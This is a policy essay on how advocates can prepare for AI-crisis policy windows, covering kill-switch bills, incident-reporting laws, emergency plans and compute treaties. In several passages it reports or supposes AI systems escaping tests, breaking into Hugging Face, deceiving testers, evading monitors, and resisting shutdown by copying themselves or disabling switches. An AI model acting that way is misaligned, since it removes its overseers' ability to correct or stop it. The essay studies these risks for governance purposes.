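A crisis can also make old warnings credible. The Sputnik post argues that a warning shot shows people the significance of facts they already knew, which should help anyone who had pointed them out beforehand. The events of September 2026 partly fit this. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Earlier resignations had drawn less attention, but Coxon's followed the summer's break-ins. Only warnings specific enough to check can earn this kind of credit, and it may go to the person who gave one most recently.

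Some officials change their minds. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum post about a Politico report, quotes Representative Jay Obernolte calling licenses for advanced AI "the wrong path" and dismissing fears of "an army of evil robots". By August 2026, Obernolte was a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend dangerous models. He is only one legislator, and the July break-ins can't be the whole explanation for his change, because he had released an earlier draft bill before them.

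Finally, officials may suspend their usual assumptions about what is possible. *Hinges and crises* lists measures that Western governments would hardly have considered before Covid-19, including closed borders, long stay-at-home orders and unconditional payments to much of the population. It also says that many of the opportunities the pandemic opened went unused. It suggests that using them may depend on whether somebody has a proposal ready, a team of experts able to advise, and a network of contacts. The post limits the comparison to crises that last weeks or years and in which governments have some role, so it does not cover an AI that took control within hours, which would leave no time to use such preparations.

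Some people find this case persuasive because they have given up on building coalitions gradually. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that the community is losing ground to token gestures toward safety, and that step-by-step coalition-building probably won't be enough. It recommends preparing plans and capacity for a sudden shift in opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster, or else after mass unemployment.

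### Why it might not

Other groups can see the same opportunity to influence policy. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) observes that corporations spend heavily on politics, especially when policymakers face a major decision. It reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which backed the safety side, so not all of it opposed regulation.

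Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects much more money for AI safety as public offerings make employees of AI companies rich, but doubts that it will buy proportionate influence. Spending through a few visible groups attracts opponents, who can often cancel its effect for a fraction of the cost. Leicht calls this "homeostasis", after the body's tendency to return to its normal state. Alex Bores, a charismatic candidate, lost his New York primary despite $19 million spent in his support. Leicht adds that such fights scare other politicians away from the subject altogether.

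The industry's money has the same problem. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's political funds were changing tactics by late October because of a backlash from both parties. Hashim notes that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered on election night. Lobbyists seem to have done better when fewer people were watching. Obernolte made the earlier comments after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, and said at the time that other lawmakers were growing more skeptical too. If that pattern is general, companies have their greatest advantage between crises, which makes a partial recovery during a crisis more likely.

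Public support is less able to overcome secrecy. Leicht warns in the same essay that AI companies may use their best models internally without releasing them. Outside experts would then advise on systems they had never seen, and an official could reasonably prefer advice from the company's own staff or an intelligence agency with access.

A crisis may also move decisions to a few people. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, including Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. An advocate who has spent years getting to know congressional committees may not know any of these people. Trump said the task force would reach out to public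 interest groups and religious organizations, among others, but being consulted gives them much less influence than being members would.

Research on the 1990-91 Gulf War suggests that presidents don't hold all the power in a crisis. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* compares several explanations of how the US government made its decisions. It finds that presidents have the most power in crises, and when they set the agenda and choose among options. Rivalry between government departments matters less in a crisis, but it still best explains how mid-level officials behave and how the options take shape. One war, in which the government had months to plan, can't establish how decisions would be made in an AI crisis. But it suggests that outsiders who never meet the president could still influence the choice through the staff who write the options.

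Officials who seek out experts after an AI disaster also may not believe them, because there would be experts on each side. A reader of Leicht's 2025 essay points to the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favored a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists disputed whether a ban was feasible or useful, and the dispute made scientists look less objective to the public.

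These objections are mostly about who would benefit from a recovery. AI safety could return to the policy agenda without the people who first raised it regaining influence, though officials could still use a proposal those people had already written.

### A simple model of waiting for a window

The disagreement is partly about quantities, so a small model can show which ones matter. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

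Suppose that usable policy windows arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, and that the point of no return is *T* years away. The chance that no window arrives in time is e^(−rT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rT). In the first window, officials adopt a policy with probability *p* if advocates have prepared it and *q* if they haven't. Preparation therefore raises the chance of adoption by:

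gain = (1 − e^(−rT)) × (p − q)

If *r* = 0.3, or about one window every 3.3 years, and *T* = 5 years, the chance that a window opens within those five years is about 78%. If preparation raises the chance of adoption in that window from 3% to 10%, it raises the overall chance of adoption by 0.777 × 7, or about 5.4 percentage points.

Officials can use a window only if they connect it with the right problem and have time to act. *The current bottleneck is political will*, whose author runs a think tank and admits to having a stake in the answer, argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened "a brief window of attention" in 2026 while policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Other windows close before officials can act. On September 16, a week after Coxon's resignation, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms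 was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy was planning to ask the Senate to pass a "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. Companies, not the government, would control the switch, and Kennedy thought nothing else could be done so quickly.

If officials misread half the windows, *r* falls to 0.15. The chance of a usable window within five years drops to about 53%, and the gain to about 3.7 points.

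Suppose the same people could instead spend the same effort on a bill already before a legislature, and raise the chance of an equally valuable policy by 4 percentage points.

| Assumption | Chance of a usable window in 5 years | Gain from preparing | Gain from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All windows usable, r = 0.3 | 78% | 5.4 points | 4 points | Prepare |
| Half misread, r = 0.15 | 53% | 3.7 points | 4 points | Act now |

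The ranking flips at *r* ≈ 0.17, or about one usable window every six years, but nobody knows the rate that precisely. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been two broad alarms about catastrophic risk from AI, in 2023 and 2026. If alarms arrive at random, two in four years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 1.8 a year for the true rate. Over that range, the gain from preparing runs from 1.8 points to almost 7, and this doesn't include the uncertainty about how many of the alarms were usable.

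The past rate of policy windows may not be a good guide either. *Warning shots a theory* argues that small incidents, public statements and job losses can all move opinion, which would make windows more frequent. But it stresses that nobody can count on a useful warning before a catastrophe.

The deadline matters as much as the rate because the formula depends on their product. If *r* is 0.3, acting now is better when the point of no return is less than about 2.8 years away. *The current bottleneck is political will* says a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away, so some of the people making this choice consider a deadline that short possible.

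### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the first window, although a proposal that fails once can return. If officials had the same chance of adopting it in every window, the gain from preparing would be the difference between 1 − e^(−rpT) and 1 − e^(−rqT). This gain is about 9.5 percentage points when *r* is 0.3 and 5.0 when it is 0.15. Both exceed the 4-point gain from the alternative, so an advocate who expects to try again should be more willing to prepare.

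Proposals also become outdated. Leicht considered the 2023 playbook obsolete by early 2025 because the politics had changed, and technical details can age faster. If the advantage of having prepared halves with every two years of waiting, the gain in the first window falls from 5.4 points to about 3.1, even when all windows are usable. Advocates can prevent some of this by revising their drafts, but the formula doesn't account for the time that takes.

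The formula counts every adoption as a success, but some laws do harm. If one adoption in five did as much harm as each of the others did good, the 5.4 points would be worth only 3.3. Leicht warns in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that legislators who feel they must do something about AI may agree to a broad ban on state laws in exchange for rules on minor current harms, and leave the larger dangers unaddressed.

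The comparison also treats acting now and preparing as separate activities, though a campaign for today's bill can also prepare for the next window by testing wording and teaching legislators about the subject. Suppose a campaign worth 4 points also raised the chance of adoption in the next window by 2 points. With *r* at 0.3, it would be worth about 5.6 points in total, slightly more than preparation alone. A campaign that made enemies could just as easily lower the chance of later adoption.

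### Acting now or preparing for later

Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends that advocates make what progress they can with today's politics, prepare blueprints for a time when officials care more, and keep making the arguments that could bring that time closer. Whittlestone concedes that this is too much for any one organization and would need coordination among several.

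Some projects serve both goals. Whittlestone suggests helping governments prepare for acute AI incidents, such as a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, because officials have reason to want this whatever they think about extreme risks. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) discusses whether the important decisions about AI will be made in one short period, and notes that some preparations seem good either way. Work that is useful in either case deserves priority, since nobody can say whether the true rate is above or below 0.17.

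For everything else, the right choice depends on how much influence a group has now. The 4 points for lobbying in the example depend on somebody in power listening today. A group that officials ignore might get only 1 point from lobbying, in which case preparing is better even if it misreads half the windows. When a group's influence is at its peak, lobbying is better, and a group that keeps revising its draft while senators are asking for text misses the opportunity it prepared for.

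Advocates can sometimes foresee when the next window will open. In early 2026, Leicht predicted that one would open soon after the new Congress took office and close around late 2027, when presidential candidates would rather campaign on AI than settle the issue. A window like this does not arrive at random, and if it is almost certain to open, preparation in the example is worth nearly the full 7 points. Leicht advises advocates to attach protections against larger dangers to issues voters already care about, because negotiators tend to drop provisions that stand alone. For example, a child safety bill could require tests for deception and flattery in AI models instead of age checks on users.

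In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's draft offered safety groups a federal version of the strongest state AI laws, better enforcement and more money for the government's testing center, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements attacking Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht interprets the rejection as a large bet that waiting would bring better terms. Leicht thought the draft would almost certainly have failed anyway, but feared that the attacks would discourage other politicians from proposing compromises.

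The groups' bet looks better after the midterms, since Hashim now expects Congress to pass something stronger. They were also lucky, because in June they could not have known about the break-ins or Coxon's resignation. The bill they gave up would probably have failed, but its replacement has not been written yet. Trahan, whom the advertisements attacked, is among the Democrats offering to write it.

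## Which proposals for an AI crisis already exist?

Trahan and other members of the new Congress can draw on emergency plans, shutdown powers, reporting rules and a treaty for AI that researchers, legislators and officials in several countries have already written. Some of these are law. The proposals differ greatly in how soon an official could use them after an accident.

### Four levels of readiness

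A scale with four levels makes the differences easier to see:

- **Idea.** Someone has named a goal, such as pausing the training of large models, without working out who would do it or how.
- **Detailed design.** The authors have settled who acts, when, and with what powers, but in ordinary prose.
- **Legal draft.** The text is a bill, an amendment or a treaty that a legislature or a conference of states could vote on.
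- **In force.** Officials can use the power, or companies must follow the procedure, today.

On this scale, the pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023 was an idea, the US Treasury's "Break the Glass" memo of 2008 was close to a detailed design, and the food and drug bill of 1933 was a legal draft. The scale measures how quickly officials could act on a proposal. It doesn't measure whether the proposal would work or who supports it, so a treaty that no government has endorsed can rank the same as a bill with sponsors from both parties.

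### Emergency plans

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, an early full treatment of the subject, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well the US government could detect and handle three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it), and a public model that helps people develop biological weapons. For each, they planned to write a plausible scenario and look for the points where the government would fail.

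In the first story, a company uses a new model to speed up its own AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its testers. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. To address such failures, Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. They also recommend an emergency preparedness unit, regular drills, and triggers that officials set in advance. Most of these recommendations are only a few sentences long and leave the choice of agency open, so they fall between an idea and a detailed design.

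A year later, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the think tank RAND concluded in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that a basic part of any such plan was still missing, a clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The five severity levels that IST proposed in 2026 fill part of this gap, but nobody is required to act on them.

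RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior National Security Council officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. An exercise produces no legal text, but it can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act, which is hard to notice in a written plan.

Much less work covers what to do once prevention has failed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where people could regain control by making extreme sacrifices and those where they could not regain it. Emergency powers are useful only in the first case. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system would have fewer ways to do damage. The distinction is sound, but nobody could be sure during an incident which case they were in.

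China has gone further than most countries in adding AI to its ordinary emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes a national emergency plan of February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. On 15 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *China*), a national standards committee adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. It follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

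These procedures are already in force on paper, but most of China's AI rules are about harmful content and ordinary security failures. An official dealing with an escaped model would have a chain of command but few instructions specific to the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary version, a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can lead a developer to stop developing or releasing a model.

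### An American shutdown order, step by step

The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example of how a ready-made proposal could work from trigger to enforcement. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. The sponsors had a text ready before the news came. The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

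The bill covers companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would work in this order:

1. **Preparation.** Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would issue rules. Companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts.
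2. **Trigger.** A "covered incident" occurs. This can be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding what it does from a monitor, or a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal nobody intended. Unintended behavior also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.
3. **Report.** The company has 15 days from learning of the incident to report it.
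4. **Order.** The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
5. **Compliance.** The company preserves the model's weights and records, warns users where practicable, and confirms that it has obeyed.
6. **Verification.** The government checks this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work, and the secretary reports to Congress.
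7. **Appeal.** The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in effect meanwhile, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.
8. **Penalty.** A company that disobeys can face a fine of up to $20 million a day after a hearing. The attorney general can also sue.

For a company that barely earns enough for the bill to cover it, that fine is almost 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. A much larger company might find the fine easier to pay, but it would still risk a court order.

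The kill switch bill would give the government no switch of its own, so a shutdown would depend on the company being able to carry it out. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that capable models can resist by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Once a model is running on somebody else's computers, an order to its developer may achieve little. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points to a political problem with letting the Trump administration decide when to use the power. The bill limits this discretion by letting the company appeal to a court, but a company could lose weeks of business before winning.

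The text also does not count an event as a covered incident if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," a flaw that would have been hard to notice on July 13. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the sealed environment, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test. Adding one sentence to the text would settle which reading applies.

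The FRONTIER Act, the larger bill from Obernolte and Trahan, would let the secretary of commerce suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk. The secretary could act before an incident, but would have to predict a much larger harm than the ten deaths in Lieu and Moran's bill. An official could act on alarming test results under the FRONTIER Act, but would have an easier case under the AI Kill Switch Act if the evidence was that a model had evaded its monitor without hurting anyone.

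The two bills also give similar powers to different departments. Wasil and colleagues asked in 2024 for clearer responsibilities among agencies, and passing both bills without reconciling them would make those responsibilities even less clear.

Both are bills with support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them. The government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 without either bill, so it already has some means of pressure, though a company might contest them in court.

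### Britain's dispute over last-resort powers

British campaigners tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament and is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that it runs. Eleven other MPs from across Parliament sponsored the amendment. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, describes its work with Sobel on the amendment in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

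The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system in a data center had contributed, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The High Court could cancel certain enforcement measures or award compensation. Data centers would also have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications with the government and hold regular exercises, which are practical preparations that few American proposals include.

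The amendment covers only AI systems that a data center makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A minister could therefore struggle to use the power against a model that a company was still testing in private, unless the order covered the whole data center.

Sobel's amendment failed in the House of Commons, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea on September 11, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. The government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the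 same system remained available or somebody developed it elsewhere, according to the BBC, as cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

This is a strong objection because the leading models come from foreign companies. It is less convincing for a model attacking British hospitals from a British data center, which is closer to the emergency Sobel described. The government had also been considering narrower powers. A week earlier, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

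On October 12, the minister for AI announced that officials were developing plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described these as first steps, so the response plan was then more than an idea but not yet a detailed design. Narayan was also considering how companies could report near misses. Britain's cyber security agency already advises organizations to keep a way to "pull the plug" on an AI agent, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, but this is only guidance.

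The government then tabled its own addition to the bill on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the addition is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026) sees a much wider reach in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warning that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. Smith also objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause.

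Smith also worries that companies will withhold their models from Britain, and cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. These figures fit the claim that stricter rules cause delays, but a company can have other reasons to launch in one market first. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on November 24 (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Work on the bill had begun more than five years earlier.

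### Laws on reporting incidents

Officials can use emergency powers only if they know something has happened. Reporting laws are the most advanced part of AI crisis policy, and two of the main ones already apply.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
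| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | Duties in force since August 2025, with enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |

The European Union has more precise reporting deadlines in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident under the code is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to report early, before they know who was at fault.

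A short reporting deadline helps only if the company has noticed the incident and the law requires a report. In 2026, OpenAI's models were on the internet for several days before the company knew, and Anthropic found a January break-in only in August. California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that it had nothing to report unless its models had also deceived it. The law would give better early warning if it covered any model that entered an outside computer system without permission.

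Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the US House of Representatives, would have certain developers report incidents to the secretary of commerce. Without this or a similar measure, a federal official may learn of an incident from California's emergency services office or from the news.

American states have given officials little power to act on the reports they receive. California can fine a developer up to $1 million but cannot order it to shut a model down. The European Commission has more authority. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is one of the few powers of its kind already in law, but it applies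 to models on the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it inside its own laboratory in California.

### Limits on building more powerful AI

Some proposals would stop companies from building the most dangerous AI systems, whereas emergency orders and incident reports deal with systems that already exist. The most ambitious is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and required monitoring of training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times the upper limit.

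The countries would enforce these limits mainly by controlling hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was being used. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, and allow members to act against a non-member state that was trying to build it.

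MIRI's proposal is a legal draft with numbered articles, but no government has adopted it as a negotiating position. It does not depend on a trigger such as a fatal accident. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that it could become less effective as better methods let AI developers do more with less computing power. The draft therefore needs regular revision.

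MIRI's treaty would require far more of governments than the Chernobyl conventions or the Pandemic Agreement do. A frightening enough event could change what the two leading governments are willing to accept, but they would also have to trust each other's inspections.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) has a similar aim but is less complete as a legal text. It sets out a detailed plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, to give people time to build international institutions and a better science of AI. In the first phase, each country would license powerful models and ban several kinds of system, including AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can break out of their environment. Some AI companies already use models to do much of their research, so the rule on self-improvement would require them to stop something they do now as well as give up a future product.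 That makes it one of the plan's most important provisions and one of the hardest to pass.

The licensing proposals in the US Congress are more modest. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who had outlined a licensing agency in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the energy secretary could change this definition only if Congress approved by joint resolution. Requiring approval protects companies from an official who keeps widening the law, but it could also leave a dangerous model trained with less computing power outside the law while Congress debates.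 For example, the bill would not cover a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, which MIRI's treaty would ban.

Companies have also set limits for themselves through if-then commitments. These are already in use, but the companies can change them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

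SB 53 has made such promises partly binding, and it also requires large developers to publish a reason when they substantially change their safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to get continuing assessments from outside verifiers licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office.

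Nobody has strong evidence about which of these limits would prevent a catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) assumed that the effectiveness of such measures is uncertain and surveyed 24 American experts in several rounds to find the most promising ones. Such a survey can show where informed people agree, but it cannot replace a record of laws that have worked.

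### Proposals for lighter rules

People who want less regulation of AI have ready-made proposals too. The best developed is federal pre-emption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. Supporters argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies, and that only a national government can handle a risk that crosses state lines. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that pre-empting them generally takes an act of Congress.

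Obernolte and Trahan's June draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years and required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Grande's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could have overridden three state laws on developers of the most advanced models, along with several other state laws.

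The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would still override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, while leaving states free to protect consumers and children. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Because the bill combines a strong emergency power that safety advocates want with the pre-emption of state rules that much of the industry wants, each side could propose it as the response to an accident.

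The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. If the pre-emption took effect sooner, California could lose its power to enforce parts of SB 53 before the federal rules were ready. Legislators could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal one replaces it.

Preparation also appeals to people who distrust early regulation. The think tank CNAS (2025) accepts the Trump administration's preference for innovation over restrictive rules, and argues that uncertainty about AI makes it more important for policymakers to understand the dangers and respond quickly. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that damaging AI incidents may become a permanent feature of life and recommends making society more resilient to them. Hotlines, drills and backup systems would build this resilience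 without stopping anyone from training a model.

The disagreement with MIRI and ControlAI is therefore largely about which disasters people can recover from. If most incidents are reversible, a government can let companies proceed and concentrate on responding well. But if one could be what Gruetzemacher calls impossible to undo, even a fast response would come too late, and only limits adopted beforehand could help.

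### Crises without a drafted response

Most of the legal texts are written for cases where a known company has a known model and can still turn it off. They are much weaker where nobody is clearly in charge. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an EA Forum post, raises two questions that the published proposals do not answer: who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public while false messages were spreading.

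The table covers only public proposals, so it leaves out any secret plans governments may have. "Partly" means someone has drafted legal text that covers some of the problem.

| Kind of crisis | Closest existing measure | Drafted response? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model causes harm, and its developer can still shut it down | The European Commission's recall power and two US bills | Yes | A clear shutdown power in US law |
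| An unreleased model escapes during a test | The FRONTIER Act's power over internal use | Partly | A clear rule on tests in the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Tests reveal a dangerous ability, but nobody has been hurt | Companies' own thresholds and the FRONTIER Act | Partly | An agreed threshold for government action |
| A shutdown cuts off services that hospitals or utilities rely on | A provision on backup systems in the AI Kill Switch Act | Partly | A plan for keeping each service running |
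| A model copies itself onto computers in several countries | Sobel's amendment, for data centers in Britain | No, beyond one country | A way to reach every company that hosts a copy |
| People misuse a model whose weights anyone can download | Incident reporting laws | No | Any means of withdrawing the copies |
| A foreign government steals a leading model's weights | Advice on protecting weights, and reporting rules | No | A plan for what to do after the theft |
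| Doctors suspect that AI helped someone create an epidemic | Ordinary public health plans | No | A fast way for investigators to search AI companies' records |
| Governments disagree about whether an emergency exists | Informal contacts between governments | No | Someone with the authority to declare one |
| Nobody can regain control of an AI system | Research on resilience | No | Protection that is in place before the crisis |

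## How can a small community prepare to act?

The existing proposals leave several kinds of AI crisis without a drafted response, and a group of a few dozen people can't fill every gap. It has to pick a few crises, prepare for those thoroughly, and keep people and money in reserve. Most of the advice on how to do this comes from advocates and policy researchers. Studies of congressional offices, crisis exercises and emergency medicine provide some evidence for checking this advice.

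### From a crisis to a draft

A small community can start by choosing which crises to prepare for. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo later posted on LessWrong, advises every AI organization to write a runbook, a list of specific tasks it could start at once, for the one to three crises most likely to make AI the top issue in American life. The memo's author expects readers to guess wrong about which crisis will come, but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none. Some people told the author that planning inspired by the memo had helped them respond to the Hugging Face break-in. This evidence is encouraging but anecdotal.

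Britain's influenza plans show the risk of preparing for only one crisis. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) found that the government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

A small AI group can reduce this risk by choosing very different crises and looking for what the responses have in common. Suppose it picks a model escaping during a test, a wave of hacking by people using a downloadable model, and an epidemic that AI may have helped someone create. In all three, investigators would need to see AI companies' records within hours, so a power to demand those records is worth drafting first.

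The next step is to match a proposal to each crisis by working backwards. The memo suggests asking what you would wish you had done by the time the crisis came. A commenter on the memo expects that a wave of hacking would lead the public to demand a ban on open models. A group that considers such a ban a mistake needs an alternative ready, such as emergency help for hospitals and small companies that cannot defend themselves. The group may also conclude that a hacking wave provides little evidence about AI systems escaping control, and that its main proposal suits a different crisis.

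Each proposal should exist at several lengths. A minister may have time for only a sentence and an aide for a page, while a legislative lawyer needs the whole text. gabsherm recommends versions short enough to anchor a negotiation but technically sound enough to survive scrutiny. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) add that drafters should fix a treaty's scope and main duties but make the rest modular, so that governments can fit it to the crisis. They cite a US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

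Drafters then have to find the legal authority and the office that would use it. Wilkinson and colleagues favor existing institutions because nobody has to build them during an emergency. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a financial shock caused by AI. If a law already mentions the danger, drafters should check whether an official could apply its definitions under pressure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" appears in California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice, but that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. A draft could instead name something an investigator can observe, such as a model running on a computer that its developer has no permission to use.

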